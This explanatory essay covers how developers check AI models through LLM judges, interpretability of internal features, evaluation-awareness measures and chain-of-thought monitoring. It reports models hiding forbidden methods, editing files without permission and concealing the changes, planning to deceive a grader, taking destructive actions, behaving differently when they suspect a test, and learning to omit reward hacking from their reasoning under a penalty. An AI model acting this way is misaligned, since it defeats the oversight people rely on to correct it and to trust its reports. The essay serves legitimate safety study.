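To check the judges, OpenAI built a test set from real conversations and from ones in which people had tried to provoke failures. Human experts labelled how serious each problem was. As a judge, GPT-5 found real problems more reliably than the older o3 and o1 models, and its severity ratings agreed better with the experts'. The judges also rediscovered known differences between ChatGPT's models, such as GPT-5 seeming less warm than GPT-4o. This makes the method credible, but users had already posted that complaint on social media, so rediscovering it does not show that the method finds new ones.

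### What Anthropic found inside Claude

Developers usually release a *system card* with a new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. Anthropic's cards for its Claude models include results from inspecting the models' internal activity, some of which concern things that their written text did not show.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the main tool, a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic gave features names such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and estimated which ones influenced the model's output. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, reports that an automated system also sampled transcripts during training and monitored features for concepts including deception and reward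 hacking (earning a reward by an unintended shortcut).

In the most dramatic cases, the model's behaviour revealed the problem before inspection did. *Agentic AI*, a newsletter, reports that early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally broke a rule and tried to hide it. One version got the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, then tried to disguise how accurate its answer was. Another found a way to edit files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history. Inspection showed that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, which supported the obvious reading of what the model had done.

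*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a training episode in which inspection added more. The model's internal activity indicated that it was working out how to hide its actions from the system grading it, but its written reasoning did not mention this. Anthropic already knew that a model should not deceive its grader, so the finding was a violation of an existing requirement, as with the diesel engine's oscillation.

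Such evidence can still help establish whether a requirement is missing. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive. Suppose a model deletes files that a user wanted to keep. If nothing inside the model represents the deletion as forbidden, developers might conclude that they failed to convey a rule. If the model does represent it as forbidden but deletes the files anyway, a clearer rule will probably not be enough. The model's behaviour might be the same in both cases, and developers can only use its internal features to tell them apart if those features are labelled correctly.

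### Models that recognise a test

Inspection may be most useful for checking behavioural testing itself. Testers assume that a model will behave in ordinary use as it does in a test. In Zave and Jackson's formula this is a domain assumption, and it may be false if the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

Models don't always write it down when they suspect a test, so counting their written remarks can't show how often they suspect one. *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that internal activity suggested the model privately considered this possibility in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests.

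The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes in detail. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Because the two measures differ, the 29 and 43 per cent figures do not show a trend.

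Cheema mainly complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the tests make it look safer than it is. A model that suspects a test might also be more willing to do something reckless, because it believes nobody will get hurt. Testers could check for these effects by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and running the same tests again. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting these signs, so the experiment is feasible at least in principle.

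Here too, Anthropic had already written the requirement. In Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have, the company asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Inspection has raised doubts about whether passing a test is good evidence that a model meets the other requirements.

In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 2026, Anthropic raised its overall assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". It attributed this to increased uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

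### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

Looking for a model's motives is much easier in its written reasoning than in its internal activity. The model produces this reasoning before its final answer, so the text is technically an output, but developers often use it to study how the model reached that answer. OpenAI researchers report in *CoT Monitoring* that a language model reading this text was much better at catching reward hacking in coding tasks than one that saw only actions and final outputs.

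Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model could avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, even if it took one. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

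During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. A developer who monitored only the hacking terms would have thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Together, the two changes have a larger effect than either alone. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the beginning and left 112 unmentioned. By the end, after both changes, with the total up 26 per cent, it would have taken 1,260 shortcuts and left about 459 unmentioned, roughly four times as many as before.

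Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling the content of their reasoning when asked to, which is another reason to be cautious about taking the text at face value.

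Developers caught the discrepancy because they also examined the solutions. The shortcuts were still visible in the code even when the model's reasoning no longer mentioned them. This showed that the reasoning, apparently the more direct evidence of the model's intentions, had become unreliable.

The same thing could happen to internal activity if developers train against what they read there, as Fel and colleagues did with chest X-rays. The network might stop using a forbidden cue, as intended, or it might represent the cue in a way the autoencoder does not detect. Google's result does not show which would happen, because the penalty applied to text. Developers can reduce the risk by using some inspection methods for checking only, not for training, and by testing whether changing the cue in the input still changes the output.
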